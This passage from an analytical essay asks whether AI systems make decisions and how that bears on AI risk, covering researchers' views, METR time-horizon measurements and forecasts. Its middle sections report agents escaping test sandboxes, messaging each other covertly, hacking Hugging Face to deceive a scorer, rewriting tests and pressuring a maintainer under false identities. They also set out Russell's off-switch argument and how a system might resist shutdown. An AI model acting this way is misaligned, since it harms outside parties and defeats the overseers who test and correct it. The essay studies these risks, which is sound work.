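LeCun also does not reserve "real" intelligence for living or conscious beings. Goldfeder and colleagues mention the view that a machine without subjective experience only simulates intelligence, but they set it aside because it offers engineers no test. They also decline to name one architecture as the only way forward. LeCun's dispute is therefore about a missing capability and whether training on text can supply it. If he is right, the danger from capable agents will not arise until somebody gives them good world models, which he is trying to do.

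### Sutton on goals

Sutton's criticism is that language models lack goals. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he called having a goal "the essence of intelligence" and said that a machine without one is only a "behaving system". Patel suggested that a language model's goal is to predict the next token. Sutton answered that this is not a real goal because it doesn't change the world, since predicting the tokens that arrive does not influence them.

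Sutton also denies that language models have a world model. In his view, they can predict what a person would say but not what will happen. Patel objected that one can ask a model how a user is likely to respond. Sutton granted that it would answer, but said this isn't a prediction in any substantial sense, since the model won't be surprised if the user does something else and won't change as a result.

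His alternative is an agent with a policy, a sense of its present state, a world model, and a value function, which estimates how well things are going. The value function lets the agent learn from a distant goal. Suppose a chess program estimates its chance of winning at 50%, then raises the estimate to 60% after capturing a knight. The increase reinforces the moves that led to the capture, long before the game ends. Most modern agents of this kind are neural networks.

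Sutton does not require the agent to choose its own goal. He says the reward can be anything, such as winning at chess or, for a squirrel, finding nuts. He accepts a goal supplied by a programmer, which Barandiaran and Almendros would reject. He therefore has no objection in principle to a machine making goal-directed decisions, whether or not they are autonomous.

Sutton is persuasive about networks that have only been pretrained, since their training doesn't measure whether their words achieved anything, but less so about current models. When Patel mentioned models that solve math competition problems, Sutton agreed that they can have the goal of finding a proof and that people have "in some way" given it to them. He thinks mathematics is special because its consequences can be computed, whereas the consequences of physical actions have to be learned. But if a reward for correct proofs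 can give a model a goal, a reward for code that passes its tests should too. If so, his claim that there is no right thing for a language model to say holds only where nobody scores the result.

Part of the dispute is about what the word "learning" means. When a payment fails and the booking agent tries another card, it changes its behaviour in response to what happened. Sutton would not call this learning, because the experience goes into a written record and not into the weights. Where the experience is stored matters for a long job, since a record may grow unwieldy, but it doesn't settle whether the agent's choice of card was a decision. A chess program also stops learning once its training has finished, and it still chooses its moves by their results.

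Sutton also says that gradient descent contains nothing that makes a network generalise well to new situations, and that researchers get good generalisation by trial and error. This doubt about how far present training can go applies to deep learning in general, including much of reinforcement learning. He treats it as a problem for researchers to solve.

Contrary to the third step, Sutton thinks that AI, or humans augmented by AI, will inevitably take over from humanity as it now is. He argues that no authority speaks for everyone, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, that they will not stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. The last premise is doubtful, since the most intelligent people do not generally run the world. Sutton thinks people should welcome the change and try to make it voluntary. Quoting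 only his claim that language models lack goals would leave out that he expects their successors to take control.

### Hinton, Bengio and Karpathy

Hinton rejects every step of the argument. In a 2023 interview with the American television programme *60 Minutes*, he agreed that AI systems understand, and that they can make decisions based on their experiences in the same sense as people. His usual reason is that predicting the next word really well requires understanding the text. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he argued that any capable agent will soon form two subgoals, staying alive and getting more control, because both help with almost any task.

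Yann LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton disagree about what language models are capable of, and the full title of Unsupervised Learning's *Yann LeCun on Leaving Meta, Breaking The LLM Paradigm* (2026) ends with "Why Hinton is Wrong". If predicting text forces a network to learn how the world works, as Hinton believes, then language models already have some of what LeCun says they lack. The experiments described earlier partly support each of them, since large models track truth fairly well but nobody has yet observed one comparing the results of two acts. Hinton's argument about subgoals doesn't show that models make such comparisons, because it concerns what a good planner would do and applies to present systems only as far as they plan.

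Bengio comes closest to distinguishing prediction from decision. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), of which he is the lead author, accepts that a system could explain and predict without pursuing goals, and he would prefer to build such systems. But the paper warns that companies are instead building agents that plan and act across almost all tasks, and that current training methods can give these agents goals nobody specified, such as self-preservation. Bengio thus agrees with the sceptics that a mere predictor doesn't act, but he denies that the leading companies are building only predictors.

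Karpathy's doubts are more practical. On Patel's podcast in October 2025, he said agents were about a decade away from being able to work like an employee or an intern. He said they couldn't keep learning on the job or use a computer well, among other things, and he thought these problems were difficult but solvable. These doubts don't depend on what "decide" means, and an agent that can't do an employee's job can still choose which file to delete. His estimate is also a year old, so his list of missing abilities may be out of date.

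### How much weight these views deserve

All five researchers know the arithmetic inside a network, yet they disagree about whether language models understand anything and how dangerous AI will be, so knowing the arithmetic doesn't settle either question. It does give a researcher authority on the first step, such as what training changes or whether a model's weights stay fixed in use. Whether selecting an act without foresight counts as deciding is a conceptual question, and Sutton's opinion on it is only as strong as his reasons. Harm also depends on what companies connect a model to and who checks its work, and a network designer may know little about either.

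These researchers' forecasts deserve less trust than their descriptions of existing systems. Sutton told Patel that he was surprised by the success of neural networks at language, and admitted that he was content to stay out of step with his field for decades. LeCun said at Brown that AI has proved harder than people expected throughout its 70 years.

Financial interests are another reason to check the arguments. LeCun is executive chairman of AMI Labs, which he founded to build world models and which gains if investors come to believe that language models are a dead end. Fortune (2025) reported talks that would value the company at about $3.5 billion before its launch, and by April 2026 it had raised more than $1 billion. Gamble, who wrote favourably about LeCun's views, discloses that the investor Zetta has invested in AMI Labs.

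But LeCun held these views long before he had a commercial interest in them. He told Gamble that he had worked on the problem for over 15 years, with little success in the first ten. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* transcribes a talk he gave while still at Meta, in which he called for systems that learn world models and plan. According to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE*, he left after Meta turned towards catching up on language models in 2025. His interest in AMI Labs may affect how bluntly he speaks, but it can't be the source of his opinion. Companies that sell language models have the opposite interest, since claiming that their products can plan and decide may attract customers even when the claim comes with a warning.

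The researchers the public hears from are also unusual. Podcasts and universities invite prizewinners with striking opinions, who make more interesting guests than researchers who think language models are useful, flawed and hard to classify. Headlines and introductions then simplify what the guests said. Patel's introduction presents Sutton's position as the claim that language models can't learn on the job, but Sutton put at least as much emphasis on their lack of goals. Someone who read only the introduction would think that better memory might answer Sutton's objection.

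A survey could correct for this, but none seems to ask researchers whether present systems make decisions. Field's survey comes closest, but its question about goals and drives concerns autonomous decisions and future systems, and few of the people Field contacted replied. A useful survey would have to ask something more specific than whether systems "decide". It could ask whether a current agent's choice of action depends on its representation of the result, and separately whether the agent has any goal that nobody gave it. LeCun and Hinton would probably disagree on the first question, and experiments on the networks could eventually show which of them is right.

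## Whether harm requires a genuine decision

LeCun and Hinton disagree about whether agents choose their acts by representing the results, but the answer might make little difference to how much damage the agents do. The step from "these systems cannot decide" to "they pose no serious danger soon" is valid only if every way for AI to do serious harm requires a kind of decision that the systems cannot make. The table lists four ways AI could do serious harm and the minimum each requires of the system.

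| Route to harm | Example | Least it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse by people | A novice follows a chatbot's advice on producing a virus | Prediction |
| Failure of an automated system that people rely on | A trading program floods the market with mistaken orders | Selection, or only prediction if a person acts on the output |
| A badly specified task | An agent breaks into a company's servers to pass a test | Selection |
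| Seeking power for goals of its own | A system disables its off switch so that it can go on existing | Goal-directed decisions to seek power, and autonomous ones for the goals to be its own |

### Misuse by people

People who misuse AI bring their own goals, so they need only useful information from the system. A model that only estimated how likely a mutation is to help a virus spread would not choose any action, but a weapon-maker could use its estimates. This is compatible with the TechCentral.ie columnist's view that any catastrophe will be the work of humans. That view correctly blames humans for misuse, but the danger to victims is the same.

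The danger of misuse depends on how much the information helps. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. They randomly gave 76 of them internet access only, and the other 77 internet access plus leading language models without the usual safety filters. For eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five laboratory tasks that together model how to make a virus from its genetic sequence, without being told which methods or materials to use.

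The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%), so the trial found no significant benefit.

This result is weak evidence that no benefit exists. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without the models and 40% with them. Because so few people in either group finished, a trial of this size would have detected a doubling of the odds of success only about 36% of the time. Some of the other results favoured the models. In the cell-growing task, 69% of people with the models succeeded, compared with 55% of those without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. In an analysis they added afterwards, the researchers estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74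 to 2.62, which includes both a modest hindrance and a large benefit.

The models were often wrong about which DNA fragments and materials to use, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. These problems reflect limits on the quality of the advice and on what a novice can learn from text, and neither limit depends on whether a model can decide. Newer models may not have the same limits. The trial ended in August 2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against using its results to estimate the worst that the most advanced models could do. On the other hand, a real attacker would have to obtain materials and set up a laboratory, which the participants didn't have to do.

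### Automated systems that fail

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system signalled that the United States had launched five missiles. Its satellites had picked up sunlight reflected from clouds. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm and did not report an attack. The system only classified what its sensors detected, and any retaliation would have been a human choice, but its error could still have contributed to a nuclear war.

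In August 2012, a faulty update caused software at Knight Capital, an American trading firm, to send millions of unintended orders to the stock market in about 45 minutes, without a person approving them. The firm lost more than $440 million. The software selected orders by rules that programmers had written, and it had no representation of the losses. A program that had represented the losses and ranked them as bad might have stopped after the first minute, so the lack of a goal-directed decision was part of the danger in this case.

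A sceptic can fairly describe both cases as ordinary software faults, for which engineers have remedies such as testing and emergency stops. But testing is harder when the rules are in billions of weights that nobody wrote, and the possible damage grows with what people connect the system to.

### The incidents of July 2026

A task is badly specified when its instructions or scoring favour something other than what the person wants. Two incidents in July 2026 show how far an agent can go with such a task.

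OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises in which an agent had to use a specified weakness in a program to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of its target programs can't be broken into in the intended way. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems and those of Hugging Face.

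Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents that found a way to leave each other messages. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, mostly about how to cheat, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

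The agents had already worked out how to produce the flags without solving the exercises. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and acted as if a scorer would search their records for signs of cheating, so they looked for ways to deceive it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly in the hope of learning how the scorer worked. OpenAI had not set up any such check, so an agent could have passed just by submitting its flag.

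The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, discovered its own incident in the same month. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking challenge with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions in nine runs, about a fifth of the 43 in which AISI used it, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. The nine runs were not independent lapses, because most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort by a single agent, and later agents reused accounts and material that an earlier one had left behind.

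In the worst case, an agent created several false identities and used them to pressure the maintainer of a public software project to accept harmful code. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* quotes the institute as calling this the clearest example it had seen of sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions.

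Neither incident represents normal use. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, and in some runs a faulty prompt made it seem that no permitted solution existed. But the agent sometimes behaved the same way when it had what it needed to solve the challenge as intended. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* maintains that the safeguards on the company's public products would have flagged its agents' behaviour as unsafe. There were human failures too. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

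### Motives, or text about motives

METR's investigators explained the agents' actions by their apparent motives. They had a language model label the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, with more than one motive allowed per agent. It labelled 97 as interested in the scorer, 89 as looking for solutions or other agents' records, 66 as wanting shared infrastructure or login details, and 21 as helping other agents.

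Many agents also wrote that the attack was outside their task. After noting this, one wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few held back on ethical grounds. One refused to take part, and another advised against emailing a stranger under false pretences. The agent that had proposed the email followed this advice. Such doubts seldom changed what the agents did, and METR found no case in which an agent tried to alert a human. These findings count against Fortune's (2026) interpretation, published a month earlier, that the AI "didn't know it was hacking" and was just completing a task.

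Someone who denies that machines decide can describe the same events without mentioning motives. Training had made some outputs more probable because they led to passing scores, and one researcher told METR that training had also taught the agents to collaborate in certain situations. When a task had no permitted solution, the network continued the transcript with text that resembled a way forward, and a program ran the commands in that text. The reasons given in the transcripts are also output from the network, and the "Baby Shark" experiment showed that such reasons can leave out the real cause.

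This account is possible, but it does not easily explain the flags. The agents had a way to pass and didn't use it, and the obvious explanation is that they represented a check that did not exist. The sceptic can answer that the paper's description of the check was in the agents' records and influenced what came next. But if a description changes what a system does because of its content, even though it is false, it plays much the same role as a belief.

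One agent's transcript even contains a comparison of outcomes, which is what a goal-directed decision would look like in a written record. The agent had prepared a trick that might have got it past the scorer. It wrote that the trick would help in less than 5% of cases and carried a risk of perhaps more than 20%, and it removed the trick minutes before submitting.

It does not prove one, because METR only observed the agents. METR couldn't change the percentages and rerun the model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it. The investigators also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read over a thousand very long transcripts, and found that it often adopted the outlook of the agent in the transcript. The list of motives may therefore make the agents seem more reasonable than they were.

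The choice between these descriptions affects what we should expect the agents to do next, but the intrusion into Hugging Face's servers was the same either way. Similarly, in AISI's incident, the institute can't say when the agent treated its actions as real and when it treated them as part of a fictional exercise, but the maintainer received real messages.

An agent can do something its operator did not want through selection alone. Keeping up a campaign for several days and getting past new obstacles probably takes more than habit. If sceptics are right that current agents make no goal-directed decisions, better agents could do considerably more damage with the same badly specified task.

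### The argument from instrumental goals

Many researchers worry most about harm from a system that resists shutdown and acquires resources. The reason to expect this behavior is that very different goals lead to the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on and gaining money, computing power or access to other systems. Researchers call this instrumental convergence, and Hinton's argument about subgoals is one version of it.

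Suppose switching a system off leads to one outcome, and leaving it on keeps three others within reach. If someone ranks the four outcomes at random, there is a 3/4 chance that the best one requires the system to stay on. If staying on keeps 99 outcomes within reach, the chance is 99%. Under most rankings, it is therefore better to keep options open.

LeCun and the computer scientist Stuart Russell argued about this in public in 2019. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* preserves the exchange, which began when LeCun shared an article he had written with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador. LeCun and Zador argued that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. In their view, evolution gave humans that drive, and a machine would not have it unless someone built it in.

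Russell replied with the example of a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. Suppose the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and there is a 1% chance that a person will switch the robot off on the way. The robot can also press a button that disables the person. Its expected reward is 0.99 if it leaves the button alone and 1 if it presses it. The best policy is therefore to press the button, and the same holds for any chance of being switched off above zero. Parlons Futur quotes him as saying that the robot needs "No hatred, no desire for power, no built-in emotions".

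LeCun answered that the robot no longer has a reason to protect itself once it has delivered the coffee. He also said that one would have to be very stupid to give a powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards, and that designers could add new safeguards when they discovered bad behaviour. Russell insisted on the narrower point that disabling the person is the best solution to the problem as he had defined it, even though nobody gave the robot a wish to survive.

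Suppose a robot gets a reward of 1 for finishing its task and can press a button that disables the person who might switch it off. If the designers subtract 0.05 from the reward for disabling the person, pressing the button has an expected reward of 0.95, and the robot leaves it alone as long as the chance of being switched off is below 5%. If that chance rises to 10%, leaving the button alone has an expected reward of only 0.90, so the robot presses it. The penalty works only if the designers foresaw both the button and how much the robot could gain by pressing it.

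Russell and colleagues had proposed a different remedy, making the robot uncertain about what people want. Suppose there is a 99% chance that the coffee is welcome, worth 1, and a 1% chance that it would do harm, worth −5, and that the person switches the robot off only in the harmful case. Leaving the person in control is worth 0.99, while disabling the person so they can't switch it off is worth 0.99 − 0.05, or 0.94. The robot therefore has a reason to accept being switched off, as long as it expects people to use the switch sensibly.

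The argument assumes several things about the system:

- It has a goal that a shutdown would hinder.
- It represents the shutdown and what would follow from it.
- It chooses acts by their results.
- It has some way to prevent the shutdown.
- Nothing else in its ranking of outcomes outweighs what it would gain.

These assumptions describe a goal-directed decision. They don't require the system to be alive, to understand anything or to have chosen its goal. The robot's goal comes entirely from its maker. Heylighen's reassurance about language models fails because a goal given to a system by someone else can still be a motive for harm.

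The argument also leaves open how likely the assumptions are to hold. In a review on his site TurnTrout, the researcher Alex Turner complains that nobody in the 2019 debate discussed the right question, which he thinks is how likely seeking power is to be the best policy, or to result from training, given a particular environment and the objectives the agent is likely to have. Developers don't choose objectives at random, and they can reward a system for accepting shutdown. A trained system's policy may also be far from the best one. But training can produce resistance to shutdown even in a system without foresight. If an agent happens to disable its off switch during training and scores better as a result, reinforcement learning makes that act more likely, even if the agent has no representation of being switched off.

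The attack on Hugging Face fits part of the argument, because the agents collected login details and access to other people's computers that might help them pass a test, although no one had instructed them to want these things. But they didn't prioritize their own survival. Several ran experiments that they expected to ruin their own tasks or end their runs, because the results would help other agents. One that thought it could no longer pass wrote that its own utility was perhaps near zero and that sacrifice was "rational".

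That is what one would expect if staying active matters only as a means, and it supports LeCun's remark about the robot that has delivered its coffee. One investigator, giving a personal opinion in Planned Obsolescence, still called the incident "a major warning shot". As evidence about power-seeking, the incident mainly concerns gathering access and resources.

LeCun's remark would not apply to a system whose own goals included its continued existence, as Barandiaran and Almendros require of an agent. Such a system would have a reason to avoid shutdown even after each delivery. This is the only part of the four routes that requires an autonomous decision, and neither incident provides good evidence of one.

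### Keeping AI to prediction

If goals are what make a capable system dangerous in this way, one response is to build systems without goals. MacDermott and colleagues note that Dennett in 2017 and Bengio in 2023 called for deliberately non-agentic systems. The blog post *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026) reports that Bengio repeated the call at a summit in Delhi, where he said that goals could bias a system in dangerous ways.

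Bengio calls his version Scientist AI. His 2025 paper with co-authors on superintelligent agents describes a system with two parts. One part proposes theories that would explain the data, and the other answers questions by averaging the theories' predictions, weighted by how probable each theory is. Suppose the system gives one theory a probability of 0.7 and another 0.3. If a drug has a 90% chance of being safe under the first theory and a 40% chance under the second, the system answers 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4, or 75%. It doesn't recommend the drug, and nothing in its training rewards it for getting the drug approved.

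The proposal revives an older debate about tools and agents. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that advanced AI could work like an online map, which shows the best route and leaves the driving to the user. The essayist Gwern Branwen replied in 2016 that people would turn such tools into agents because agents are more useful. An agent can act without waiting for a person to read its advice, and it can learn from trying things out.

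It takes very little code to turn a predictor into a system that acts. Suppose a predictor estimates, for each command a booking agent could issue, the chance that a traveller reaches Lyon before noon. It gives 0.90 for buying an ordinary ticket and 0.97 for also breaking into the railway's computers to hold the train for her. A short program that issues the command with the highest estimate will break in. The predictor has no goal, but together with the program it makes a goal-directed decision. A company that sells the combined system will probably attract more customers than one whose product only displays the estimates.

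Bengio proposes using the same ability as a safeguard. The predictor could also estimate the chance that each command would do serious harm, and a program could block any command whose estimate exceeded a threshold, such as 1%. This would stop the break-in if the estimate were accurate. People would still have to set the threshold, as they do for a biopsy, and the companies that run agents would have to install the safeguard.

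Training can also give a predictor an incentive to influence the events it predicts. Suppose a system forecasts whether customers will rush to withdraw their money from a bank, and the chance is 30% if nobody sees a forecast. Its best forecast is then 30%, with an average loss of about 0.61 on the logarithmic measure used to train language models. Now suppose customers read the forecasts, and a forecast of 95% alarms them so much that the chance of a rush really becomes 95%. The average loss falls to about 0.20. Training that scores published forecasts would therefore favour the alarming one, and the system would be selecting its output for its effect on customers. Developers can avoid this by scoring the system only on past events, or on forecasts that nobody saw before the outcome.

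Using a predictor without such incentives, and without a program that acts on its estimates, would remove most of the danger from badly specified tasks and power-seeking, but much less of the danger from misuse. A system that answers scientific questions accurately would be more useful to the novices in Hong and colleagues' laboratory than the models they had, so its operators would still need to control who can use it and what they can ask.

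## How the answer affects when serious risks arrive

Whether AI systems can make decisions matters more for some risks than for others. A short calculation shows how much the answer should change an estimate of when serious risks will arrive.

### From a view about decisions to a date

Let *q* be the probability that present methods, meaning large neural networks trained and run roughly as companies do now, can support the kind of decision a given risk requires. Suppose the risk of a disaster by some date is 10% if they can and 2% if they can't. The lower figure is not zero because researchers might find better methods before that date. The total is:

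risk = *q* × 10% + (1 − *q*) × 2%

Someone who thinks *q* is 0.8 should put the risk at 8.4%, and someone who thinks it is 0.2 should put it at 3.6%. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody knows the real ones. But even someone certain that present methods can't support such decisions should still put the risk at 2%. Anyone who claims there is no serious danger soon must therefore also be confident that no better method will appear in that time.

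If the date is ten years away and both risks build up evenly, the person with *q* = 0.8 expects the total risk to reach 3.6% after a little over four years, while the person with *q* = 0.2 expects it to take the full ten years.

The dispute matters little when the two conditional risks are close. Misuse requires only prediction, so an AI that makes goal-directed decisions might be just slightly more useful to an attacker. If the risk of misuse is 5% with such an AI and 4.5% without it, the totals are 4.9% and 4.6%. The two risks also tend to converge at later dates, because researchers have more time to find other methods. If the risks are 30% and 25% by 2060, the totals are 29% and 26%.

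The value of *q* depends on the kind of decision. It is nearly 1 for selection, since agents already choose among commands. It is lower for goal-directed decisions, because no experiment has yet shown a language model comparing the results of two acts, and lower still for autonomous decisions.

### What a time horizon measures

Measured performance gives some indirect evidence about *q*. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) introduced the best-known measure, the 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that an AI completes half the time. METR pays professionals to do most of the tasks and records how long they take. It then runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts success from the human time. The 50% and 80% horizons are the task lengths at which the curve predicts those success rates.

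The horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long an agent can work alone. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

In its original paper, METR found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had a horizon of about 110 minutes. By the end of 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had reached about five hours, and Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, reached about 12. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours but an 80% horizon of only 3 hours and 6 minutes.

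The longest time horizons are very uncertain. METR warns on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

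If every minute of work carried the same independent chance of a fatal mistake, a model's 50% horizon would be about 3.1 times its 80% horizon (ln 0.5 / ln 0.8 = 3.1). For Mythos Preview, it was more than five times as long. The shape of the fitted curve affects this ratio, but the high value suggests that the model fails some short tasks even though it can do much longer ones. METR found the same pattern with OpenAI's GPT-5. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

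Equal multiples of human time also differ in how much difficulty they add for an AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data and estimated from it how human time translates into difficulty. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the early growth in horizons may have been easier to achieve than it appears on the chart, but recent growth has come in the range where longer tasks are harder.

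METR also warns against reading too much into its tasks, which come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity and have clear instructions and automatic scoring. The people it timed were skilled but new to the project, so a regular employee would often have been faster. Agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

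An agent can inflate its results by cheating, for example by rewriting a test so that it always passes. METR uses software and manual checks to flag suspicious runs, and several people review them before correcting the scores. Cheating isn't evidence that the agent can't choose, though, since finding a way around a scorer can take many choices.

### Repeated choices under feedback

METR's typical example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what they have already tried. METR does not count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one.

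Suppose an agent has to find out why a shop's website charges some customers twice. It suspects the payment form and changes it, but the test still fails. The log shows that the second charge comes from a program that retries slow payments. Switching off the retries stops the double charges, but payments then fail whenever the bank is slow. The agent has to turn the retries back on and make the program check for an earlier charge before retrying. A list of actions written in advance would have failed at the first unexpected result.

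To succeed at such tasks, a system must therefore choose many acts in sequence, each depending on the results of earlier ones. METR's original paper attributes the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and a greater ability to adapt to mistakes. That is evidence for a higher *q* where a risk requires goal-directed decisions, because a system that responds to results in this way behaves as if it were choosing acts for their effects.

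A system could handle many surprises with a large stock of good habits, so handling them well does not prove that it makes genuine decisions. "When a test fails, read the log" is a useful rule even for a programmer who doesn't know what the log will contain. But the more varied and unfamiliar the surprises, the less plausible it is that stored habits cover them all.

Success at long tasks does not show whether an agent can make autonomous decisions. METR supplies the goal of every task, so an agent could complete a project lasting a month or longer without having any goal of its own. A researcher studying autonomy would have to look for a goal that nobody gave the agent and that it pursues across unrelated tasks, even when this makes it perform worse on them.

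### Results since October 2026

METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. It includes much longer tasks and some that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, describes continued exponential growth on some capabilities and weaker results where success is hard to check. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But models were improving on these tasks too. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, while models a year earlier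 had been clearly below it.

The companies' internal figures show a similar gap. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. The task length at which agents succeed half the time on this work is therefore probably no more than about three hours, far below METR's figure for Mythos Preview. Success rates also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

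In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam uses company data to estimate that the 80% horizon for real work is about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible tasks. He calculates that estimates based on benchmark scores are 41 times too long for Google and 33 times too long for OpenAI.

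Part of this gap comes from whose time is measured. Naam notes that an expert in a particular field may do METR's tasks up to ten times faster than the people METR timed. Even that difference would leave a factor of three or four unexplained. People also give better agents harder jobs, which can hide progress. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, notes OpenAI's warning that staff may have changed the tasks they delegate as models improved.

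*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Kelly Hong, 2026) reports tests of six models on tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research organisation. None met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, including the two that lead its general index of AI capabilities.

These results are good reasons to discount forecasts that treat METR's chart as a measure of all work, but they are weaker evidence about whether AI agents can make decisions. An agent can fail at office work because it lacks context, because nobody told it what good work looks like, or because its tools break. A new employee with the same problems would also do badly, and nobody would conclude that she can't make decisions.

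Another METR study looks at how quickly the methods themselves may change. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its pace from March 2024 to October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so outsiders can't check the conclusion properly. The index behind it also covers easily verified tasks and may exaggerate the improvement.

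If METR is right, the acceleration matters even to someone who thinks *q* is low, because faster research makes it more likely that somebody finds a method that can support the missing kind of decision. If that raised the lower conditional risk from 2% to 4%, the total risk at *q* = 0.2 would rise from 3.6% to 5.2%.

### What the forecasts are about

Forecasters give very different dates, partly because they are forecasting different things. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May 2026 survey of AI experts, members of the public, and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of prediction). The AI Futures Project, a research group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, published its *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* in August 2026. The table also includes a large 2023 survey of AI researchers.

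| Forecasters | Milestone | Condition | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, 2026 | Artificial general intelligence: beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost | Most panellists agree before 2100 that it exists | Median 2050 |
| Superforecasters, 2026 | The same | The same | Median 2047 |
| Experts, 2026 | 80% success on software tasks that take a person eight hours or more | None | Median 2030 |
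| AI researchers, 2023 | Unaided machines outperform people at every task | Science continues without disruption | 50% by 2047 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines could fully automate every occupation | Science continues without disruption | 50% by 2116 |
| Brendan Halstead, AI Futures Project, 2026 | Automated Coder: the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | Progress is as fast as technically feasible | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 |

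The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that general intelligence exists and, if they do, a median date of 2050. That implies a chance of roughly 40% by 2050 (80% of 50%), so the unconditional median is later. Likewise, the experts' conditional 25% chance by 2039 becomes about 20%.

Forecasts also depend on how the question is worded. Researchers surveyed in 2023 gave dates 69 years apart for machines outperforming people at every task and machines being able to do every occupation, although the first seems to imply the second. Some respondents may have thought about single tasks when answering one question and whole jobs when answering the other. Neither date can be a precise estimate of when a danger arrives.

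The AI Futures Project's dates are earlier because its milestone, Automated Coder, covers only coding and because it extrapolates trends. Its simplest method uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its forecasters, estimates that uplift is now 2 and expects it to be 20 at the milestone. He assumes that uplift minus one doubles every five months, so growing from 1 to 19 takes log₂ 19, or about 4.2, doublings. That would take about 21 months, which puts the milestone in spring 2028.

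The result depends heavily on the starting point. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly a lower bound for present uplift. From there, uplift minus one has to grow from 0.04 to 19, which takes almost nine doublings and moves the date to 2030. His central estimate also relies partly on surveys of Anthropic employees, who may overestimate how much AI helps them. The project combines this method with two others, based on time horizons and company revenue, and its forecasters then adjust the result by judgement. Halstead lowered the model's 70% chance by January 2030 to 60% because the forecast seemed overconfident.

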